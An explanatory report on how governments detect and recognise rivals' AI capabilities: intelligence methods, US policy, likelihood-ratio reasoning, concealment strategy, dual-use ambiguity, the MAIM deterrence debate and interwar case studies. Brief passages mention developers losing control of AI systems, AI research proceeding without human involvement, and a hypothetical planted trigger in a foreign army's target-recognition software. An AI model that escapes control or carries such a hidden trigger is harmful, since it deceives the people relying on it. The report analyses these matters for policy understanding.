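# How governments learn of a rival's AI capability, and why they may recognise it only when it is used militarily

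## What governments need to know about a rival's AI, and who tries to find out

Governments gather intelligence on foreign artificial intelligence (AI) to learn what other countries' AI systems can do, who is building them, and who uses them for what. The CIA was already worried about Soviet advances in the field in 1964, and had noticed, for instance, that Soviet researchers were using machine learning to judge quickly how serious a burn was (Mulligan, 2026, *Espionage in Our AI Future*). Today private companies build most of the leading general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. They publish some of what they do, sell some of it and keep the rest secret, so anyone with an internet connection can now learn part of what a spy agency wants to know.

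A government that learns early of a dangerous foreign AI system has time to repair its defences, restrict exports or redirect its own research. If it wrongly believes that such a system exists, it can spend just as much on the same measures and may push its rival into building one.

### Capability, programme and deployment

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone runs it, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or picking out tanks in a satellite photograph. A programme is the people, money, chips and data behind a system, and the institution that brings them together. Deployment is an organisation's use of the system for its own purposes, whether in an office, in a cyber operation or at the front.

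An analyst can learn a lot about one of these and still know little about the others. She can watch a data centre go up in satellite photographs and estimate its power supply without knowing what models its owners train there or how good those models are. She can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can run it) and measure its performance, but no test will show her whether an army has installed a copy, and the developer may be holding back a better model. Film of a drone hitting a moving vehicle shows that somebody has deployed a system, but it may not show whether software or a pilot chose the target.

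The US government divides this work roughly into programmes, deployment and capability, though it doesn't use those terms. The Trump administration set out its AI policy in a July 2025 Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). On programmes, the plan calls for intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". On deployment, it directs the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to keep updating a joint assessment of how far rival security establishments have adopted AI tools. A testing centre in the Commerce Department is largely responsible for assessing capability.

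### From a first sign to a decision

Four things have to happen before a government responds to a rival's AI. Detection means finding any sign that a foreign programme or capability exists. Attribution means establishing who owns or operates it. Assessment means that analysts judge what the system can do and how it compares with their own country's. Recognition comes when decision-makers accept that the rival has the capability and act on it.

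Suppose that a navy secretly trains a model to break into the control systems of foreign ports. A diplomat from a neighbouring country hears an engineer talk about it at a conference but does not follow the jargon and reports nothing, so detection fails. A year later, satellite photographs show a new substation beside a data centre. The neighbour now has a sign of the project, but attribution fails because its analysts credit the site to the cloud company that owns the building and miss the navy that rents half of it. Then a defector names the navy. The analysts cannot get access to its model, so they test the cloud company's public model, find it mediocre and wrongly assess the navy's as much the same. Eventually they learn of their mistake from an intercepted message and report, accurately, that the navy can stop the ports. Their minister reads the report during a week with two other crises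 and funds no defences. The government recognises the threat only the following spring, when the navy uses the model and the ports' cranes stop moving.

Newspapers would report each of these failures the same way, as a government taken by surprise, but the remedies have little in common. More satellites might have helped with detection but would not have helped the minister. Something like the minister's failure seems to have occurred with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It surprised many American policymakers, although some open sources had been discussing the company for months, as Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) noted in a set of IAPS comments on the Action Plan.

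### Who does the noticing

Intelligence services sort their collection by method. *The Intelligence Edge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses the standard list of human, signals, geospatial and open-source intelligence.

Human intelligence comes from people with access whom an officer has recruited. It can reveal the most of the four, because a well-placed engineer may know both how an unreleased model performs and which ministry ordered it. But the officer has to know what to ask. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, argues that the usual practice of headquarters sending the field a list of questions is too slow for AI and purely reactive. An officer who happens on something that nobody asked for will not see its value and will not report it. Mulligan thinks the agencies should seek information on subjects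 including frontier model performance, military uses, export-control evasion, new sources of training data and incidents in which developers lost control of a system. He would give every case officer basic training in AI, and he thinks many AI researchers are uneasy enough about their work to make unusual recruits. He also warns that a source who has lost his access, or never had any, can feed a language model the names and structure of his organisation and get back plausible secrets to sell, with forged documents to match. Mulligan is writing about what officers ought to do and makes few claims about what they do now, so none of this measures how often AI leads go unreported or how often agents invent them.

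Signals intelligence consists of intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. An eavesdropper may learn what a programme's managers tell each other about its results, or hear a military unit discussing the software it uses. CSIS expected AI to make interception harder by helping rivals secure and encrypt their networks.

Imagery, the main part of geospatial intelligence, can show physical infrastructure such as buildings, fences and power lines. Commercial satellites have made much of this imagery available to outsiders, which CSIS saw as a way to free secret satellites for harder targets. Imagery cannot show how well a model performs. Nuclear weapons are easier to assess in this respect because a test shakes the ground. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mentions a seismic station in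 Kazakhstan that picked up a Chinese test on 22 June 2020. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much electricity a training run uses, but nothing they can measure from abroad shows how capable the resulting model is.

Open-source intelligence includes budget documents, testimony at hearings, academic papers, industry reports and company accounts, as well as newspapers and social media. Analysts can learn a lot about a commercial AI programme from these sources. The Beijing developer Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, could include Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million in an assessment of the company's model. Open sources contain much less once a company starts working for an army, because neither has much reason to announce the work.

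Scientific and technical intelligence is the branch that studies foreign research, technology and weapons. Its analysts draw on all four kinds of collection and work out what a paper, a photograph and an overheard remark amount to when put together. *Strategic latency and warning*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report by private-sector experts, focuses on people, both individuals and connected groups. It suggests that they may matter more for recognising a technology's potential than deep knowledge of the technology itself. On that view, an analyst should watch where a rival's best researchers go to work, as well as what they publish. This differs somewhat from Mulligan's view that unfamiliar jargon is the obstacle, though he too wants only familiarity from his officers and leaves the expertise to headquarters.

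Government testing bodies are newer. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the American one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since been renamed again, and NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists its duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and looking for backdoors in adversaries' products. The centre leads unclassified evaluations and works with the intelligence agencies on methods. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does comparable testing, some of it on unreleased models that developers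 share voluntarily.

These bodies can measure capability directly, which satellites cannot do, and they can do it quickly. CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model on 17 July 2026, about a month after the model's release on 16 June. But testing works best on systems that a rival has chosen to show, because a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to give an American agency an unreleased model, and an army is even less likely to do so.

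Outside researchers, companies and journalists supply the rest. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that smugglers had taken more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, as Peter Wildeford noted in the IAPS comments. Foreign operators use AI companies' products and attack their networks, and the companies may notice before any government agency does. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants to hear from them about such attacks and about attempts to extract and copy a model's abilities. It says it has "repeatedly heard" that the government does too little to engage the leading firms on counterintelligence.

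Beijing can draw on the same kinds of source, but in different proportions. American companies sell their models worldwide and describe them at length, so Chinese analysts can learn a good deal about American capability without using spies. Finding out what the Pentagon does with those models, and what the companies keep in-house, is as hard for them as finding out the same things about China is for American analysts.

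### The 2021 recommendation and its aftermath

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it on AI and defence, and the commission delivered its final report in 2021. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, which summarises one chapter of the report, told the agencies to "prioritize and accelerate" the collection of scientific and technical intelligence on adversaries' capabilities and intentions. This would need analysts with much more technical skill. To lead the work, the commission proposed that the Director of National Intelligence appoint an Emerging Technology Collection Executive within the National Intelligence Council, the body that writes the agencies' joint assessments. The recommendation takes up a few lines in a chapter that mostly deals with how the agencies should use AI in their own work by 2025.

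Another congressional commission had already called in 2013 for renewed emphasis on scientific and technical intelligence and better management of competing collection programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Intelligence Challenged by Foreign Technological Innovation*. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, described one obstacle in the Director's office, where the officials with insight into rivals' technology reported to one deputy and the director of science and technology reported to another. The Academies said this arrangement created "unhelpful compartmentalization". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Intelligence Offices Could Benefit US in 'Techno-Economic Competition'* reports that the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the 2021 commission, went further and proposed two new intelligence organisations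 for technological and economic competition.

The Action Plan of July 2025 came closest to an official answer. It makes the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office jointly responsible for prioritising, collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Unlike many other items in the plan, this one names no lead agency, a gap the commissioners had wanted their executive to fill. The plan did produce visible work on testing, including an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that NIST presented as a response to it. But Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of IAPS pointed out at the time that CAISI had no basis in statute, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress.

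In the summer of 2026, Congress was considering two intelligence bills for the coming fiscal year, both at the committee stage. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version on 20 July, and the chairman, Rick Crawford, spoke of a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race". According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and require agencies to show how they fund open-source intelligence work.

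The Senate committee had approved its own bill in May by 14 votes to 3. The bill would require the National Security Agency to run a three-year pilot scheme for sharing threat intelligence with frontier AI developers. The Director of National Intelligence would have to analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed it. Intelligence officers could take fellowships at technology companies. The bill would also abolish the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit and the post of chief data officer.

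Most of this protects American technology or governs the agencies' own use of AI, and little of it deals with finding out what rivals have. The Senate bill would set up a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but nothing similar for AI. The commission's call for priority became policy, but its proposal for a single official responsible for collection appears in neither the Action Plan nor the published analysis of the Senate bill. These omissions are weak evidence of inaction, because the committee keeps its budget decisions in a classified annex and agencies can reorganise their collection without a statute.

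### The claim that recognition waits for use

A more pessimistic view is that these arrangements all matter less than they seem to, because governments tend to recognise a rival's new capability only when someone uses it militarily, in war or in a cyber operation. The idea draws on Thomas Mahnken's study of how American intelligence followed foreign military innovation between the world wars. A single good counterexample would refute the claim that recognition never comes before use. The claim worth debating is that recognition usually comes with use. Testing it requires a range of cases and three dates for each: when evidence reached the government, when the government acted, and when the rival first used the capability.

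The claim is supported by cases in which a government held good evidence of a rival's capability for a long time but officials acted only after an attack. It is weakened if officials restricted exports, paid for a defence or changed a research budget before any attack, and gave the rival's capability as their reason. Cases in which the rival hid its work so well that there was nothing to find should not count as support, because late recognition then shows a failure of detection and doesn't show how decision-makers treat evidence they have.

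False alarms are hard to count for or against the claim that governments may recognise a rival's capability only when it is used militarily. A government that arms itself against a capability its rival never had shows that officials will act before any use, which counts against the claim. But it also shows that officials who act early can be wrong, and a minister who remembers the last false alarm has some reason to wait for proof. The public record favours the claim, because military use makes headlines, whereas the evidence that a government quietly recognised a threat in time may still be secret.

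## Why early evidence is ambiguous, and why states hide or show what they have

Until a rival uses a new AI capability, almost all the evidence outsiders can see has an innocent explanation. A defence ministry may order chips to train AI for weapons or to modernise its payroll system. A laboratory may publish a high test score because its model is good or because it needs investors. Military use is harder to explain away, so an official who waits for it is less likely to be embarrassed by a false alarm. Meanwhile, the rival has its own reasons to limit what outsiders can see.

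The theoretical case for late recognition is stronger for capabilities that nobody has seen before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The paper argues that policymakers with no concrete evidence or experience of such a system will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and that their complacency may lower the risk of preventive war.

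There are also reasons to expect governments to recognise a rival's capability before it is used militarily. Weak signs add up if they come from separate sources, and governments can reasonably take many precautions long before they are sure. A state that wants to frighten its rival has to show what it has. A government may even recognise a rival's capability gradually, with no single event to trigger it. Huw Roberts, in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), notes that Chinese companies lead in some practical uses of AI, such as robotic installations and smart cities. He thinks that if the benefits compound, American policymakers could slowly realise they had backed the wrong approach.

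### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the rival has the capability than if it does not. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would turn up just as often either way and should change nobody's mind. To update a belief, an analyst writes it as odds and multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

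In this example with invented numbers, analysts start with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a neighbour's army has an AI system that can break into a power grid without human help. The army then publishes a procurement notice for AI chips, which the analysts think is twice as likely if the system exists. A contractor claims a record score on a hacking benchmark (a standard set of test problems), which they think is three times as likely if the system exists. Later they confirm that the army has used the system in an operation. They treat this confirmation as only 50 times as likely if the system exists, because even a confirmed report can be mistaken.

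| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Procurement notice | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Benchmark claim | 3 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Confirmed operational use | 50 | 300 to 9 | 97% |

After two signs, the analysts think there is a 40% chance that the army has the system, and after the third they think there is a 97% chance. A minister who does little after the second sign and a great deal after the third may be responding reasonably to the evidence.

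The early signs still matter. Without them, the same report of use would have raised the analysts' estimate from 10% to only about 85%. Evidence other than military use can also shift the estimate a lot. Four separate signs with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81, which is higher than the ratio for the confirmed operation.

The signs are seldom independent. If two newspapers and an embassy all report the contractor's claim from the same press release, analysts who have already counted the release gain no further evidence about the army from the other reports, because journalists and diplomats would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. An analyst who counts the claim a second time, again at a ratio of 3, arrives at odds of 18 to 9 and a belief of 67% on no new evidence. Less obvious links between signs cause the same error. A boom in commercial AI would make both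 chip orders and benchmark claims more common, so an analyst who has already counted the order may need to give the claim a ratio below 3.

The likelihood ratio from use can also be far below 50. Suppose the analysts know only that the army broke into a grid and that it employs skilled hackers who could have done it. The break-in might then be 1.5 times as likely if the army has the AI system as if it doesn't, which would raise the analysts' estimate that it has the system from 40% to 50%. They have learned that the army can break into grids, but very little about whether it needs people to do so.

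How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. As a rule of thumb, it should act once the odds that the threat is real exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. If strengthening the grid needlessly would be a twentieth as bad as leaving it open to a real attack, the threshold is about 5%, and the analysts' starting belief of 10% was already enough. If bombing the neighbour's data centre on a false alarm would be nine times as bad as holding back when the system is real, the government should wait until it is 90% sure. The claim that governments recognise a capability only when it is used is therefore most plausible when the response being considered is drastic. A government has less excuse for putting off inexpensive precautions until it is attacked.

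### Showing for deterrence, hiding for war

A state can influence how much evidence its rivals get. Showing a capability may deter an attack, while hiding it keeps an advantage in case deterrence fails. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, described a mixed policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), explains why a state often cannot both hide a capability and gain from showing it. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but other capabilities, which the paper calls clandestine, may stop working. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the navy took years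 to recover part of its advantage. If a state claims to have such a capability but offers no proof, its rival will probably not believe it. In the terms of the example above, the claim has a low likelihood ratio because states that are bluffing make it too.

Most earlier scholars held that states have little incentive to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019/20), qualify this for long rivalries in peacetime. They find that a state is more likely to signal a capability if it could be duplicated and the rival may be unable to counter it.

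Their earlier essay gives a case at each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command and control, including over nuclear forces. The programme would have been very valuable in a war, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The method of interception was useful but hardly unique, and the sluggish Soviet bureaucracy would have found it hard to change its radio procedures.

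Deception can sometimes ease the trade-off between showing a capability and hiding it. In the 1980s, as Green and Long tell it, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding them false information about how stealth worked. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat and perhaps to focus their research, but it had no evidence of a working countermeasure. Holmes (2020), a professor at the Naval War College, recommends this method more generally in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long's later article. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details. Holmes also thinks that secrecy has a military drawback that Green and Long neglect, since a crew that never practises with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

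The history here comes from the Cold War, mostly from the American side, and some of it depends on sources with a stake in how it is told. Theories of concealment are also hard to test, because the known cases leave out the best-kept secrets.

A display can also mislead. Holmes, citing the strategist Edward Luttwak, recalls that Soviet designers crowded their warships' decks with missiles, guns and antennae, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less formidable. Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime, and Holmes thinks this still describes China's modern destroyers, which resemble American ones from the outside. A state may even want its rival to overreact. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* recommends revealing some capabilities so that adversaries spend money on weapons that do them no good, and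 counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the Cold War successes. For the rival government, such a success would be a false alarm, or at least a badly exaggerated one.

A government's secrecy about its own programmes also hinders its analysts. To compare a rival's capability with her own country's, an analyst has to know both, but the most sensitive American programmes are open only to people on short access lists. Green and Long write that very few officials routinely see the whole picture of American and adversary clandestine capabilities, and that those few are senior and busy. An analyst outside that circle might report a foreign breakthrough without knowing that her own government had made the same one years before, or had already built a defence against it.

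### AI capabilities likely to stay hidden until someone uses them

Green and Long's reasoning also applies to AI, though their discussion of these cases does not mention it. A state should hide an AI capability until using it if a rival could easily counter it once warned and the state would struggle to replace it. The state must also be able to develop and test the capability in secret.

States have good reason to hide their sabotage of another army's AI. For example, an intelligence service might tamper with a foreign army's target-recognition software so that it overlooks any tank with a certain pattern painted on its roof. The service can test the trick at home on a stolen copy. If the victim learns of the sabotage, its engineers can remove the advantage by retraining the software or switching it off. The service therefore has nothing to gain from revealing it before a battle. Even then,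 the sabotage may stay hidden, because the victim could blame the missed tanks on dust or bad cameras.

Knowledge of a particular flaw in a rival's port software also loses its value once revealed, because the rival can repair the flaw. A model that finds such flaws remains useful after it is revealed, because its owner can use it to find more. The owner could announce the model, and even demonstrate it on its own software, without revealing any flaw it means to exploit. The rival's only general remedy would be to repair its software everywhere, which is slow. On this reasoning, governments should hint at what their models can do and say nothing about the individual flaws.

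Rivals will probably learn of general-purpose models first, because the developers want customers and because knowing how good a model is does not give a rival a defence against it. Armies also have reason to parade drone swarms, for the same purpose as they parade tanks. AI that helps a commander plan a campaign is harder to demonstrate convincingly. Publicity would do it little harm, but outsiders could not tell whether a plan came from the software or from a talented staff. Rivals may learn of it gradually, through contractors' sales material and officers' memoirs.

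If a programme would leave no trace, analysts are about as likely to find nothing whether or not it exists, so a search that finds nothing should barely change their estimate. The capabilities that states have most reason to hide are also often the hardest to recognise in use. A tampered sensor looks like a broken one, and an AI-assisted break-in looks like the work of human hackers. Even after an attack, the victim may not recognise such a capability, or may mistake it for something else.

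### When civilian and military versions look alike

Even when a government hides nothing, its AI capability can be hard to judge, because the same chips and models have both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Volpe, examines why states agree to limit some of these "dual-use" technologies but not others. It covers 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and scores each on two properties.

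The first property is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian activity. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, whether engineers develop them along different paths, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish because cargo ships do not have heavy armour and large guns. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore had no inspections, and the parties relied on their own intelligence services. Military and civilian nuclear programs are much harder to tell apart. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

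The second property is integration, or how widely armies and businesses use the technology. It determines how much an inspector might learn beyond what he came to check. States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because a reactor reveals little about the rest of an army. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped in principle, but the administration feared they would expose secrets about other American military and civilian space systems. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and expect AI to fall into it.

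Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. The same chips run chatbots and military models, training looks much the same from outside, and an army can run its software on ordinary servers. Converting a general-purpose model to a military task can be very quick, since it may need only new instructions or some extra training. Finding a large data centre may therefore be weak evidence that its owner has a military programme, even if analysts estimate its size accurately, because an owner without such a programme could be almost as likely to build one.

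The argument needs some changes before it applies to intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with agreements, in which each state decides how much to let others see. A spy does not need the rival's consent, and a stolen contract that names the customer can settle a question that many photographs would leave open. Some military AI would also be easy to identify from the inside. For example, a model trained on the radar signatures of foreign bombers has few civilian uses. But Vaynman and Volpe are right that an outsider would need access to the inner workings to find this out.

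Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 set a precedent by restricting only the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons, which everyone could observe. They acknowledge that under this approach states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Such a treaty would make late recognition part of the rules, although it would not stop a state from strengthening its defences earlier.

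Ambiguity can also give a state a reason to let inspectors in. In 1967, while negotiating over nuclear inspections, West German officials worried about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors. But they also recognised that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, making an attack less tempting. A government with a large but peaceful AI programme might accept inspections for the same reason if its rivals were threatening to destroy the programme.

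### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would disable a threatening project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or, if necessary, with missiles. Since every government knows this, each has a reason to hold back. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on acting before the dangerous system exists. The proposal singles out one trigger for such action, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement.

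If states could do this reliably, they would recognise the most dangerous capability before it was used. They would have to detect the capability in advance, and critics doubt that they can. Jason Ross Arnold made the most detailed case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits.

Arnold thinks governments will watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest signs to track, but new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. Washington might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design altogether. His main example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. Roberts's account for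 RUSI makes the example somewhat less striking. The training run for V3, another DeepSeek model, cost only $5.6 million, but hardware, labour and experiments brought the total far higher, and Western companies had already tried many of the same techniques. DeepSeek's progress still surprised people who had been counting chips. The release was commercial and involved no military use, yet it caused American technology shares to lose $1 trillion in value in a day.

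Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might come and go before analysts understood it, and that a government that feared this might strike on weak evidence. Development will also spread across many laboratories and sites, which strains intelligence services. Finally, the spying that MAIM depends on looks much like the theft of research secrets, and the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to understate its progress. This last point closely fits Green and Long's reasoning. A state might ordinarily show its AI to deter an attack, but under MAIM showing too much could provoke one.

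Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that even if an AI project were conducted in the open, a rival might be unable to tell how dangerous the resulting system would be. AI progress is also gradual, with no unmistakable moment like a missile launch, so a government would have to choose when to risk a war. It would need to be very confident that its rival was about to get superintelligence and that superintelligence brings decisive power. They think either Washington or Beijing might fail to understand what was happening and do nothing.

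Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but attribute this risk to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even without MAIM, which would at least add agreed warnings, graduated steps and inspections. They also dispute how poor visibility is, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can obtain their information. They add that intelligence services routinely spy on rival technology and don't need a special alarm to prompt them.

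One critic, David Abecassis, suggested that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also think that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

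The reply is persuasive that abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects any easier to see, but less persuasive on whether states could see enough to carry the policy out. A recursion that lasts a year gives a rival plenty of time only if the rival knows it has begun, and a data centre running automated AI research may look from outside like one serving customers. The argument from lax security is stronger, since a spy inside the laboratory could tell the difference. But laboratories can tighten their security, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to make them do so. Inspections could provide the missing information, though Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect states to be slow to adopt them without strong cause.

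The size of an AI project also affects how easily rivals can detect it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work. States could plausibly keep track of a good share of them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. According to the paper, a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and specialised chips, but might miss a handful of people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware. The critics' objection therefore loses force only as long as progress requires large teams and vast data centres.

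Sabotage also requires the high confidence described in the bombing example, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Some researchers at RAND prefer measures that require less certainty. A government that strengthens its networks against a system that turns out not to exist will have wasted some money but not started a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would try to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

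## How intelligence services recognised earlier military innovations

Between the two world wars, Japan, Germany and Britain developed new ways of fighting, and a small number of American officers tried to keep track of them. The US Army's intelligence division shrank from 282 officers at the end of the First World War to 44 by 1922, according to *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, a history of American assessments of Japan. Historians can now compare these officers' reports with what the foreign forces could actually do, which nobody outside government can yet do for intelligence on AI.

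### Mahnken's nine cases

Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, made this comparison in *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), which examines nine cases from 1918 to 1941. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*, Forest's (2003) review of the book, reports mixed results. American intelligence services sometimes missed a new weapon or doctrine completely, and at other times collected accurate information but failed to see what it meant. But Mahnken also found successes that had some influence on American weapons and tactics, whereas earlier historians had mostly dismissed them as ineffective.

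German armour was one of the intelligence successes. Germany formed its first panzer divisions in 1935, and the American attachés in Berlin were talented and on close terms with German officers, who let them learn some closely held secrets. An American captain, Albert Wedemeyer, studied at the German war college from 1936 to 1938. What the attachés and their colleagues in Britain learned helped to shape the organisation and doctrine of American tank forces, according to Forest. Some American officers had wanted a separate armoured force for years, but the US Army did not set up its Armored Force until 10 July 1940, less than three weeks after France surrendered. The Americans had detected German armour and done much of the assessment before the war, but they made their biggest decision only after German tanks had won in France.

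The United States learned about Japan's ramped landing craft by watching Japan's war in China. During the fighting around Shanghai in 1937, Victor Krulak, a young Marine lieutenant, photographed Japanese landing craft whose bows dropped to form a ramp, so that troops could run straight onto the beach. He sent a report to Washington. By his own account, he found it in a file there two years later, with a note dismissing it as the work of a crank. The Marines eventually took up the idea, and by 1941 the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins was fitting ramps to landing craft for them. The United States recognised the innovation only after Japan had used it militarily, but still in time, because the two countries were not yet at war.

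Allied intelligence services largely missed Germany's early work on missiles. The German army moved its rocket engineers to Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937, and American intelligence learned little about the work there before the United States entered the war. Britain did better, though late. In 1943 British officers overheard captured German generals talking about rockets, and photographic interpreters then found the rockets in aerial pictures of Peenemünde. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that they were real, but the Royal Air Force bombed the site that August, ten months before the first flying bomb hit London and more than a year before the first rocket did. Britain thus acted on a rival's new capability before the rival used it, relying on several separate signs that were each open to dispute.

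Mahnken found three patterns in his cases. Intelligence services tend to monitor established weapons more than they search for new ones. They pay more attention to technology and doctrine that have already worked in combat. And they find an innovation easier to identify if their own forces are exploring it too than if those forces have rejected it or never taken an interest. He blamed much of this on organisational habit, because services that rely on past experience look for small changes to weapons they already know.

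Armies had been using tanks since 1916, and the Americans were experimenting with their own. The Marines were already working out how to land on defended beaches when Krulak took his photographs. Long-range missiles had no combat record, and the American forces had shown little interest in them. The preference for what has worked in combat is also the best historical support for the claim that governments recognise a capability only when it is used militarily, although Mahnken describes only a tendency.

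Nine cases from one country over 23 years cannot show how common the tendency is. Mahnken also derived the patterns from the cases they explain, so they would need testing on others. The officers he studied had tiny staffs and depended heavily on attachés, whereas today's agencies have satellites and far larger budgets. The pattern about shared interests is easier to trust, because people still recognise what they already understand. American and Chinese laboratories train their leading models by broadly similar methods, so analysts on each side should follow the other's ordinary progress fairly well. They would be more likely to overlook a method that their own country's engineers had tried and abandoned.

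### The Zero fighter

The Zero fits these patterns less neatly. It was a fighter, a type of aircraft that every air force watched and built, and it had been fighting in China for over a year when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American pilots were still shocked by how good it was. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis based largely on attachés' reports in the American archives, shows how this happened.

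In the 1920s the Americans knew Japanese aviation very well because the Japanese told them about it. The American naval attaché in Tokyo could write and ask the Navy Ministry how many aircraft it had and get a full answer. When he asked about reserve personnel, the ministry replied that the number was "difficult to express it in figures", and a slightly embarrassed Japanese officer later explained that there were none. Attachés visited factories and air stations, where designers and workmen answered their questions. They reported that Japan bought the best foreign aircraft it could find and copied them, which was broadly true at the time.

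By 1937 Japan was no longer just copying foreign aircraft, but it had also stopped letting foreigners inspect its own. Attachés had to rely on press releases and chance sightings, and they filled the gaps with the common belief that Japanese aircraft were copies. In July 1939 the American naval attaché and both his assistants did get to spend an hour inspecting a G3M bomber. They thought it well made but took it for a copy of a German Heinkel, while other Americans thought it was a copy of a Junkers. Japanese engineers had designed it. Pyke found only one report that drew the right conclusion from an aircraft's details. In 1938 the Chinese had shot down and tested an A5M, the Zero's predecessor, and the American officers who described it concluded that Japan no longer needed foreign supplies to build aeroplanes.

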